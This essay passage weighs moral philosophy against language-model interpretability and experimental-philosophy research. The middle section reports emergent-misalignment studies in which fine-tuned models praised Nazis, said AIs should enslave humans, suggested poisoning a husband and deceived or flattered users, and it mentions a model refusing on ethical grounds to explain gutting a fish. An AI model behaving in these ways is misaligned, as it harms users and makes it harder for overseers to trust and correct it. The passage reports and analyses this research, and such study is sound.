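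The models can still distinguish the theories, since the written instructions worked. *Where Paths Split* reports some success with finding places inside a model where utilitarian and deontological pathways diverge and blocking one branch. Xu and Sun also tried steering along the difference between the two theories. This had about a tenth of the effect of instructing the model. Stronger steering had a quarter to four tenths of the effect before the answers deteriorated too much. A single direction therefore doesn't capture much of what makes a model reason as a Kantian rather than a utilitarian.

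### How the contrast shapes the result

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what the researchers subtracted. Suppose a toy model's activations contain two numbers, and sentences about theft average (3, 1), sentences about cruelty average (3, −1) and neutral sentences average (0, 0). If we subtract the neutral average from the other two, the directions for theft and cruelty have a cosine of 0.8, and we might report that the model represents wrongdoing as one concept. If we instead subtract the theft and cruelty averages from each other, the same activations give the directions (0, 2) and (0, −2), which have a cosine of −1, and we might report that the model represents theft and cruelty as opposites.

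The same thing happens with more categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* lets researchers contrast a foundation with either conventional breaches or the other foundations. If we take five categories of equal size and subtract from each the average of the other four, the five results always add up to zero. Anything all five foundations share cancels out. A researcher who used only this second contrast couldn't find a shared component, however large it was.

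Using the same contrast for several concepts can also create a shared component. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, when the probes for six non-moral concepts all used the same pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations. This happened because every probe had partly learned to recognise the pool. Xu and Sun's shared component has a similar origin, since both of their vectors started from the same neutral instruction.

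The choice of labels also affects the results. The 14-model study used five foundations because its version of the theory has five, and the OLMo study used six. Recent revisions of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality, and a rival theory of morality as cooperation has seven domains. Probes trained on seven labels would have produced seven directions, probably distinct ones. The 14-model study also kept only Reddit posts that people had confidently given a single label. This would have excluded posts in which disloyalty and cruelty were hard to separate, although such posts are the most likely to show where the concerns overlap.

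The results still have some value. The models had not seen the foundation labels, and a direction built from short scenarios could have failed entirely on Reddit posts. The case of loyalty and authority shows that different labels don't guarantee widely separated representations in a model. But the studies can't provide a count of moral concerns that doesn't depend on the list the researchers began with.

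### From distinct concerns to several values

If later studies solve these problems, and everyone agrees that models represent care, fairness, loyalty and the rest as distinct, does it follow that there are several basic values?

If a library were written entirely by followers of Mill, its authors would still write separately about theft, cruelty and broken promises, because these involve different motives, victims and remedies. Mill himself thought people should usually rely on familiar moral rules rather than calculate how each act affects happiness. A model trained on this library would need to distinguish kinds of wrongdoing to predict the next word, so it would very likely develop distinct directions for them, even though every author was a monist.

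The argument for pluralism therefore needs a further premise, that when a model represents two moral concerns as distinct, neither is explained by the other or by anything more basic. We have no reason to accept this. A model surely represents ice and steam differently, and both are H2O. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* makes the missing premise easy to overlook when it concludes that the foundations are "irreducible geometric dimensions". A direction is irreducible in geometry if we can't build it by combining the others, whereas a value is irreducible in ethics if it doesn't matter merely because something else does. Mill could accept that loyalty is irreducible in the geometric sense and still hold that it matters only because of the good it does people.

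The results don't settle the psychological question either. A harm-based account predicts that people or models will condemn both betrayal and desecration because they perceive harm in them, even if they can tell the two apart. To test that, researchers would have to vary the perceived harm while keeping the betrayal the same, and see whether the condemnation changed.

Pluralists might hope for more from dilemmas, since Ross thought that a duty we override still counts for something. The OLMo study trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol and gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. A typical dilemma's direction drew about equally on the two foundations in conflict, and the study suggests that the model represents the tension itself rather than a judgment already made. But the two foundations together accounted for only about 12% of a direction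 at its best layer, compared with 4% for pairs unrelated to the dilemma. The probes also only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, so the models never had to resolve a dilemma. Even a monist deciding what the nurse should do would need to register both the pain and the protocol before working out which course does more good.

Xu and colleagues found that when their deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed, the models' decisions were less consistent over repeated attempts, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. They acknowledge that hard questions might cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency. Someone who believed in a single value would also waver when it was hard to tell how much of that value was at stake.

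### From a shared direction to one value

The opposite inference starts from what the foundations or theories share. If a model represents betrayal, cruelty and injustice partly along the same axis, perhaps they are all wrong for the same reason.

Training a model on a library written by followers of Ross would produce that axis too. They would think betrayal and cruelty violate quite different duties, but they would call both wrong and write about guilt, apology and punishment in both cases. The model could predict a lot of this text by using a single representation of wrongness throughout. Pluralists accept that wrong acts have wrongness in common, but deny that a single thing makes all of them wrong.

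The missing premise is that whatever wrong acts share inside the model makes them wrong. This assumes a lot. A model may well have a direction for danger on which smoking and ladders both score highly, but this wouldn't show that they kill people in the same way. The "endorsement" that the 13-model study describes sounds much more like a verdict than a reason for one. The shared part may not even be specifically moral, given the overlap with grammar and price that Cho and colleagues found.

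Moore's theory gains little support, though it might seem to survive this objection because he thought that what good things share is simply goodness. He still had to say which things are good and to argue that the right act always produces the most good. Ross denied this, holding that a promise can be binding even when breaking it would produce slightly more good overall. Both philosophers would expect a model to represent good things as having something in common, so finding that it does gives us no reason to prefer either theory.

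### Whether the main theories converge

A different hope is that the main moral theories will turn out to agree. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles whose general acceptance would have the best results. Xu and Sun found that Kantian and utilitarian vectors are interchangeable, which may seem to support Parfit's claim.

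Xu and Sun consider this reading in one sentence but prefer to interpret the shared component as a request to apply some framework. The overlap with legal and economic perspectives supports them, since Parfit's claim that moral theories converge doesn't extend to law or economics. Even without that evidence, the inference would have to assume that theories agree about what is right whenever their vectors have the same effect on a model. The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that assumption. When the researchers told the models in words which theory to use, the answers gave clearly different reasons, and the vectors were interchangeable because they didn't convey that difference.

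The experiment also compared the wrong theories to test Parfit's thesis. Parfit argued for a convergence involving rule consequentialism, but Xu and Sun tested act utilitarianism. An act utilitarian might approve of a surgeon secretly killing one patient to save five. A rule consequentialist can join the Kantian in condemning the surgeon, because a rule that allowed such killings would make people afraid of hospitals. Parfit also had to revise each theory to make it agree with the others, whereas a model has learned the theories mainly as their defenders and critics have stated them. If the revised theories disagreed about even one case, his thesis as stated would be false, however similar their vectors were.

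### What each side can use

A pluralist can use these studies to support a modest claim, that human writing distinguishes moral concerns well enough for a program to learn some of the distinctions without anyone labelling them. This counts against a monist who thinks only philosophers ever saw a difference between disloyalty and cruelty, but not against Mill, who had an explanation for the difference. The pluralist would also have to accept the awkward results and explain why loyalty and authority are separate values when models barely separate them. They can easily do this by pointing to a soldier whose officer orders him to abandon a wounded friend, since the two values conflict there, but we can understand that conflict without consulting a model.

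The shared component gives monists some support against pluralists who think values differ too much to be compared at all. If a model can place betrayals, thefts and cruelties on one scale in roughly the order that people do, people's comparisons between different kinds of wrong must be regular enough to learn. But Ross, who was a pluralist, could agree, because he thought that we do make such comparisons, though without a formula.

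An experiment that none of these studies ran could help the monist further. Researchers could take scenarios from all six foundations and vary only how much anyone suffers, keeping the betrayal, disobedience or desecration the same. If suffering alone accounted for nearly all of an act's position on the shared axis, harm-based psychology would gain considerable support, and the monist would have a candidate for the one basic value. The monist would still have to explain acts that people condemn although nobody seems to suffer, such as vandalising a grave that no one will ever visit, by arguing either that they are not wrong or that someone does suffer.

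## Whether good traits belong together

A pluralist like Ross, who thought that justice and helping others are separate duties, could still believe that nobody can have a truly just character without also being kind. Several ancient philosophers held that the virtues, admirable character traits such as courage and justice, come only as a set. Experiments on language models have revived interest in this idea because training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others.

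### The virtues as one, and the virtues as a set

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether wisdom, temperance, courage, justice and piety are distinct parts of virtue, as the eyes and ears are parts of a face, or five names for one thing. Protagoras thinks they are distinct parts, and points out that many people are brave but unjust. Socrates argues that courage is a kind of knowledge, roughly of what is worth fearing. To have it, someone must know what is good and bad for people, and the same knowledge would make them just when dividing property and temperate when eating. On this view, the virtues are a single kind of knowledge that we call by different names in different situations.

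Aristotle makes a weaker claim in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thinks that courage and generosity are different traits, since one concerns fear and the other money, but that nobody can fully have either without the other. A fully courageous person faces the right dangers for the right reasons, which takes practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances. But any vice distorts that judgment. A greedy person, for instance, overrates money and so misjudges which risks are worth taking for it. Full courage therefore requires freedom from greed and every other vice.

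There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of having or lacking the five virtues on Socrates's list. If each virtue requires the others, only two are possible, having all five or having none.

The standard counterexample is the brave villain, such as a bank robber who runs back through gunfire to rescue a wounded accomplice. Aristotle can reply that the robber has only "natural" courage, a temperament that children and animals can also have. He compares natural virtue without practical wisdom to a strong body without sight, which falls harder because of its strength. This reply makes full virtue very rare, and a critic may suspect that Aristotle has protected his claim by defining virtue to exclude counterexamples.

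Decent people may be better counterexamples. A surgeon can be honest and brave but impatient with colleagues, and it is hard to see how that impatience impairs the surgeon's judgment about danger. Aristotle's own list of virtues also poses a problem, because it includes magnificence, which is spending large sums well. He says a poor person can't have it, so a poor person with every other virtue would still lack one.

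### Training on insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

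When the researchers then asked it about other things, its answers included praise for Nazi ideology and the claim that AIs should enslave humans. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a user told a retrained model they'd had enough of their husband, and it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers about 20% of the time after this training and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The rate depends on the questions, and Quanta Magazine reports only 5.9% on a larger set. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

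Betley and colleagues compared the model with three others. One was trained on secure code, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws, for instance for educational purposes. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it changed. The researchers suggest that the assistant's perceived intent, and not just the content of its answers, produces the misalignment.

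The second comparison shows that bad traits, in this case complicity and malice, do not always go together. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same malice when asked innocent questions.

Other narrow training has similar effects. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences with numbers like 666, and it too became misaligned, mostly when the researchers formatted their questions like the training examples. They also found the effect in a base model, so it can't depend entirely on post-training.

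### Personas and directions inside the models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), they used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature whose activity rose notably more after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. They called it a "misaligned persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature made its answers misaligned. Steering retrained models away from it reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less in one trained to give bad legal information.

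One of the passages that activated the feature most strongly is a transcript of two German airmen in 1941 laughing about firing into a crowd in an English market square. People who fly low over enemy territory for fun presumably have some of what we call courage. The transcript could be a clear example of the brave villain, so the feature's response to it is no reason to think that courage requires justice.

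The company also reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to return the retrained model to 0% misalignment. Such quick recoveries may be misleading. In its own experiments, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced an almost immediate recovery largely to a difference in answer length between the two sets of examples. When the lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

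Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different training sets have very similar directions for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this does not hold in general; if it did, it would be the most promising result for the view that good traits belong together. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

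They also used a training set of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. In a second model, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from bad medical advice. Giving patients dangerous advice is seriously wrong, but liking a badly played recorder isn't a vice at all. If the two produce nearly the same direction, that direction is unlikely to represent viciousness as such. This resembles Cho and colleagues' finding that models mix moral value with other kinds of value.

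Misaligned models also differ in how they misbehave. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 training sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in how much they showed each behaviour.

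*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports similar results from a questionnaire on moral foundations. Misalignment changed the models' average score across all the foundations from −0.319 to 0.004, but their score for authority versus subversion hardly changed, from −0.029 to −0.031. The −0.031 is an average across models misaligned through trivia, which scored −0.113, and models misaligned through code, which scored 0.052.

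### Training on good behaviour

The unity thesis is about virtues, so a more direct test would be to train a model to behave well in one area and see whether it improved in others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues did this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026), using a small model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They wrote four constitutions, or statements of principle. Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth, "Subordinate", required the model to accept human authority and the function people assigned to it.

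For each constitution, another model revised harmful answers until they fit the principles. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In the narrow versions of the experiment, all 500 revised answers concerned a single kind of misconduct, either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, to test whether training against harassment made the model's answers about weapons safer.

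The narrowly trained models became safer in general under all four constitutions. They also tended to endorse the outlook behind their own training. For example, the model trained narrowly on consequentialist answers agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with deontological ones. The constitutions differed in how well their effects spread, and the one that worked best after broad training wasn't always the best after narrow training.

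This is better evidence for unity than the insecure-code experiment, but a simpler explanation is that the model may only have become more willing to refuse dubious requests. That would improve its results on both harassment and weapons, but it isn't the same as becoming more just or courageous. The sample answer that Del Pinal and colleagues print is consistent with this explanation. When a user plans to rob a convenience store, the model calls the plan illegal and unwise and declines to help.

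The Subordinate constitution is a further problem for an Aristotelian. Del Pinal and colleagues based it on Aristotle's notorious account of the values that suit a naturally subordinate being. Aristotle thought that natural slaves lacked the capacity to deliberate, so in his view they couldn't have practical wisdom. If training in obedience spreads good behaviour just as training in virtue does, the spread isn't a sign of practical wisdom.

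In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) uses the same term for a different method, in which a model being trained on code hacking repeatedly asks itself whether its conduct is ethical and learns from the answer. This largely prevented the misalignment. The results were nearly the same whether the question appealed to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, to what Jesus would do, or to what a reasonable law-abiding person would do. Models evidently have some rough grouping of acceptable conduct that very different descriptions can pick out.

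### Who has read the results as support for unity

*Sorry Charlie StarKist Wants AI With Good Taste*, an article in the technology trade press, describes the retrained model as having acquired a bad disposition, where one might have expected only a bad habit. It explicitly connects this to the view of Plato, Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas that the virtues are interconnected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said something similar about models without mentioning the ancient thesis. *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!* (Clark, 2025) quotes him as calling the result possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that "all good things are successfully getting tangled up with each other", including things like secure code.

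An Aristotelian could add a better argument, based on the case where the user asked for the insecure code. Writing it was then honest help, and the misbehaviour did not spread. Aristotle thought that virtue involves acting for the right reasons, so he would expect a change in apparent reasons to matter more than a change in the code.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more guarded. They call the result a positive update, "albeit a minor one", in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They strongly doubt that the "goodness" direction in a model is real goodness, because many things go along with goodness in most cases but diverge from it in others. The direction might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite a model that refused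 on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also point out that a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it.

Their doubt about the concept seems right, and the recorder solos strengthen it. A direction could represent whatever polite, conventional people approve of, and a model would then treat rudeness, treason and bad taste as related. The approved traits would be unified, but hardly in the sense Socrates meant by the unity of virtue.

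### Why misbehaviour spreads

Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, told Qureshi (2026) that the model most likely changes the character it is playing. Pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of speaker. To predict an assistant who sneaks flaws into people's code, it has to adopt a character who would do that.

We can put his explanation in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a character given the code is proportional to the character's prior probability multiplied by the probability that the character would write the code. A general villain and a saint whose one secret vice is sabotaging software might be equally likely to write it. Training on the code then doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. If human writing makes the villain fifty times as likely as the saint, the villain remains fifty times as likely, and the model will give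 a villain's answers to other questions too. When a user has asked for the flaws, an ordinary helpful teacher would also write the code, and is more likely than either.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favourite soup and a liking for Wagner. Together the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. Practical wisdom doesn't connect a liking for Wagner with a desire to conquer Europe; the only link is that Hitler had both. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) also found that training on a character's dispositions produced stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on incorrect advice.

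But a misaligned model doesn't behave just like one told to play a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that its answers differ markedly from those of base models role-playing toxic characters. Li and colleagues found that the retrained model's answers tended to be more evil when the test question was closer to the average training example, as measured in the original model's activations. The average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. Models that were only prompted to play an evil character showed no such trend.

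That result fits a simpler explanation that doesn't involve character. Sabotage, cruelty and bigotry appear together in human writing, so a model represents them similarly, and training that strengthens one strengthens the others. These associations can also involve non-moral features, such as format. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing their content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. If a shared bad character caused the misalignment, a change of format shouldn't reduce it by about half.

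A model may also learn to be bad in general more easily than it learns to be bad only when writing code, because the narrow lesson requires an exception for everything else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a narrow solution, but found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

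A model can learn to misbehave only in a narrow domain if its training examples require it. Evans's team trained a model on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for everything else. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. This selective misbehavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's good traits require each other.

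These explanations may all be partly true, and none of them requires the virtues to be unified. A defender of unity could accept them and still ask why human writing contains so few people who are otherwise very good but sabotage software. Perhaps such people are rare in life because the virtues do belong together.

### From villains in text to virtue in people

That answer gives the optimist an argument:

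1. Training a model towards one vice gives it others.
2. This happens because human writing associates the vices.
3. Human writing associates them because they go together in people.
4. If the vices go together in people, nobody can have one virtue without the rest.
5. So nobody can have one virtue without the rest.

The first premise is broadly true, though the spread is uneven and varies with the training examples. The second is plausible because the association depends heavily on what models learned in pretraining.

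The third premise is much weaker. Novelists make a villain cruel to his dog as well as dishonest in business so that readers recognise him quickly. People arguing online accuse their opponents of many unrelated faults, and someone who dislikes a politician's policies may well start to see cowardice and vanity too. Vices could therefore often appear together in writing even if they were distributed almost at random among real people. To learn whether vices occur together in people, researchers would have to observe people, and a language model trained on stories about them is a poor substitute.

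Even if the vices went together in people, the fourth premise would be false. The unity thesis implies that someone who lacks justice also lacks full courage, but not that this person is a coward, let alone an admirer of Hitler. A person can lack every full virtue and still be mostly pleasant, and Aristotle thought most of us are somewhere between virtue and vice.

Aristotle also thought that vices come in opposed pairs, such as cowardice and rashness, or meanness and extravagance, so nobody could have all of them at once. He says there is one way to be good and many ways to be bad. Evans says much the same about models, which might be bad by being pro-Nazi or by caring only about making paperclips. The different profiles that Domingues and colleagues found therefore don't count against Aristotle's view, but the spread of misbehaviour doesn't support it either.

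Correlation is also the wrong kind of evidence for the thesis that having one virtue requires having them all. If courage and justice had a correlation of 0.9 in people, some people would still have one without the other. Even one such person would refute the thesis if the traits measured were full virtues. If they were only natural virtues, Aristotle allowed that a person can have one without another, and a high correlation would be an interesting fact about temperament.

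### What a defender would need to observe

A defender of Aristotle needs evidence that losing one virtue damages the judgment that another depends on. Suppose an accountant discovers that her employer is cheating the cleaners, and she will probably lose her job if she reports it. Whether reporting it is courageous or foolhardy depends partly on how much the cleaners' treatment matters, which is a question of justice. Whether to swim out to a drowning child in a rough sea doesn't depend on justice in this way.

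Researchers could weaken a model's sensitivity to unfairness and then ask it for advice on both cases. If only its advice to the accountant got worse, they would have found the sort of dependence Aristotle described. But they would have to decide beforehand what counts as good advice, so the result would rest on a bridge premise about courage and justice. They would also need to show that human judgment works the same way, and to repeat the test for the other virtues.

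Protagoras could accept the result of such an experiment and still say that most of the model's courage had survived the loss of justice, because it still gave courageous advice about the sea. Aristotle would say that advice which fails the accountant was never fully courageous. Although they would agree about what the model did in each case, they would disagree about how much someone must get right before we call them brave.

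## What surveys of moral intuition have been thought to show

How much someone must get right before we call them brave is partly a question about how people use the word, and experimental philosophers study questions like this. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) describes the field as using systematic observation to test empirical claims that come up in philosophical arguments. Most studies give people a short story and ask for a judgment about it, but some don't involve intuitions at all. Eric Schwitzgebel checked the holdings of 32 academic libraries and found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy, which is some evidence against the view that studying ethics makes people good.

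Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether data on how people make moral judgments matter to ethics. That debate is the closest precedent for the dispute about language models, since surveys and probes both start from what people tend to say about right and wrong. Some experimental philosophers want to describe ordinary concepts. Others test whether judgments shift with things that shouldn't matter, or look for the processes that produce the judgments.

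### Mapping a concept

For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits, knowing that it will harm the environment and saying he doesn't care about that at all. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the second group said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference among 42 more people who read about a lieutenant sending his soldiers into, or out of, the line of fire.

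The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, so the result surprises philosophers who think whether an act is intentional depends only on the agent's state of mind. Knobe came to think that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival explanations. One is that blaming the chairman biases people's judgment of what he intended. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accept, as Knobe notes, that moral considerations affect how people use the word "intentionally", but they think people may say it only because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman.

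In a model, researchers could reverse the moral direction that Cho and colleagues found and see whether the difference between the two stories disappeared. If it did, they would know that moral evaluation was causing the model's answers, whereas Knobe had to rely on a correlation of 0.53 between people's ratings of praise or blame and their answers about intention. But they still wouldn't know whether the influence was part of the concept or a bias in applying it, the same uncertainty that arose when moral information affected Qwen's grammar ratings. The model's training data may also have included Knobe's paper, in which case the model's answers could come from the published results.

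Even a perfect description of the concept wouldn't settle what the chairman deserves. Knobe himself says ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal".

### Order, wording and professional philosophers

The best-known test of whether irrelevant factors affect experts' judgments is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one story, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people will die, so A becomes the programme under which 600 die. A story about a nuclear meltdown has the same structure.

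Among the philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the first story they read was about saving people, and 79% chose it when the first story was about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

The researchers also asked about two trolley problems, one where someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar and one where someone pushes a hiker in front of it. Across all participants, 24% of those who read about the switch first rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first.

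Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half over the trolley problems, but order and wording affected their answers just as much.

### Finding the process

Shaun Nichols and Knobe randomly divided 41 people into two groups and told both about a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens. One group then read that a man in this universe, Bill, burns down his house and kills his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. In this group, 28% said Bill was not fully morally responsible. The other group answered a general question about whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. These results are hard to reconcile, because if nobody in that universe can be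 fully morally responsible, Bill can't be either.

As Sytsma and colleagues explain, random assignment supports the conclusion that the different questions caused the different answers. It doesn't show how. Horror at the murders might make people more willing to blame Bill, or a detailed story might make his choice easier to imagine. Further experiments would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

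Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery identified more precisely a process behind intuitions about moral luck. Two people drive home equally drunk, and only one hits a pedestrian. Many people judge that driver more harshly, and some philosophers conclude that luck can affect how much blame we deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kneer and Machery traced the difference to hindsight bias. People who know that an accident happened overestimate how likely it was, so they think the driver was more negligent. If this bias accounts for all of the extra blame, the harsher judgment doesn't support the philosophers' conclusion.

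Researchers can't change how likely a juror thinks an accident was while keeping everything else in the juror's mind the same. With a model, they could try to steer along a direction for probability and see whether blame changed too. This would test the hindsight explanation more directly than a survey can, but only for the model's verdicts. Applying the result to jurors would require evidence that the same process operates in them.

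### From unstable intuitions to distrust of philosophy

Some experimental philosophers use results like these to argue against a common way of doing ethics:

1. Moral philosophers use judgments about cases as evidence for or against principles.
2. Judgments about cases shift substantially with order and wording.
3. Order and wording make no difference to what is right.
4. (Bridge premise) A judgment that shifts substantially with something irrelevant to its truth is unreliable.
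5. Philosophers' judgments are no steadier than other people's.
6. So the judgments that philosophers use as evidence are unreliable, and philosophers shouldn't rely on them without independent support.

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reject the first premise because they think philosophers rely on arguments about cases, not on intuitions. They are right that philosophers usually give reasons. But when a philosopher objects that utilitarianism would let a surgeon kill one patient to save five, the objection works only if we judge that killing the patient would be wrong.

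The shifts are well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that about 7 in 10 results in experimental philosophy replicate, a higher rate than in psychology, and the effect in the disease and meltdown stories is very large. Since the participants got their wording at random, at least 47% of the philosophers (79% minus 32%) would have chosen differently with the other wording. Suppose one of the two programmes is the right choice. If it is the risky one, 68% of philosophers chose wrongly when they read about saving and 21% when they read about dying, an average of about 45%. If it is the safe one, the average is about 56%. Both averages are close to the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin.

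Perhaps the wording is relevant. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then affect choices equally in the first and second stories people read, but choices in the second story moved closer to an even split.

It is harder to say how many moral judgments are this unstable. In these stories, the expected number of deaths is the same under both programmes, so neither may be much better than the other. Changing the order of the questions moved the average rating for flipping the switch by one point on a seven-point scale, but moved the rating for pushing by only 0.3. It is very unlikely that any order would lead people to approve of pushing the amputee in front of a train. The argument therefore gives us no reason to doubt that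 such cruelty is wrong, but philosophers need harder cases than this one to choose between moral theories.

According to *Experimental Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds*, which criticises Machery's book, Machery thinks philosophers should abandon a significant part of their traditional practice, including questions about what is metaphysically necessary. That conclusion goes well beyond what responses to two trolley problems and a disease case can establish.

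### The expertise defence

Most early studies questioned people with no philosophical training, and many philosophers replied that experts would do better, as they do in law or mathematics. Kevin Tobia and colleagues point out that this reply works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no level of expertise that made the effects smaller. Professors who specialised in ethics rated the two trolley cases as equivalent 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than the other philosophers' shift, though the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about the trolley problem were no less affected.

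Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people. In one story, Carl can make a noise that will divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Lay people's agreement that he should make the noise depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. Framing had no significant effect on the philosophers in this story, but it did in a version of the disease problem. Across all five stories, the effect on philosophers was somewhat smaller than on lay people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage with some irrelevant factors, but that nobody can tell which ones without testing.

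A better defence might rely on principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Their later study didn't reproduce this for the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Philosophers endorsed it 59% of the time after one order and 62% after the other. If philosophers' principles are more stable than their verdicts, they could use the former to correct the latter, although a stable principle can still be false.

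### Considered judgment

Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, objects that surveys measure the wrong thing. When philosophers say "we would call this knowledge" or "we would not call this a sincere moral judgment", they mean that people would say so if they were competent with the concept, thought about the case in good conditions, and answered only on the basis of what the words mean. They are not predicting how people will answer a survey. Kauppinen calls the responses people would give under those conditions "robust" intuitions, and the ones surveys collect "surface" intuitions.

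Kauppinen borrows an example from Saul Kripke. Some people forget to carry when they add large numbers. If we worked out what they mean by "plus" from their answers alone, we would conclude that they mean some strange function other than addition. But they do mean addition and sometimes get it wrong, as they would admit if someone showed them the mistake. He thinks we can distinguish mistakes from meaning only by talking to people, asking for their reasons and comparing cases with them. Stich did roughly this when he discussed pigs with his students.

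This is a good objection to treating a single survey as a map of a concept, as Adams and Steadman's explanation of the chairman study shows. It is less effective against the studies of philosophers, who are competent with moral concepts if anyone is. A 15-second delay allows much less reflection than a Socratic dialogue, but if philosophers' published judgments are robust, it is strange that so many of their opinions depend on which case they read first. Dialogue can also distort judgments, because a teacher who leads students through a series of cases chooses the order.

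A model would let us examine this last problem. A person can't undo having discussed pushing the hiker, but researchers can restart a model and take it through the same dialogue in every order. If it ends with the same verdict each time, order isn't responsible for that verdict. The model's final answer still isn't a considered judgment of the kind Kauppinen wants. It may have changed its answer because the questioner seemed to want it to, and even a steady answer depends on the judgments in its training. We couldn't treat that answer as the independent opinion of another careful person.

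### Four ways of using the data

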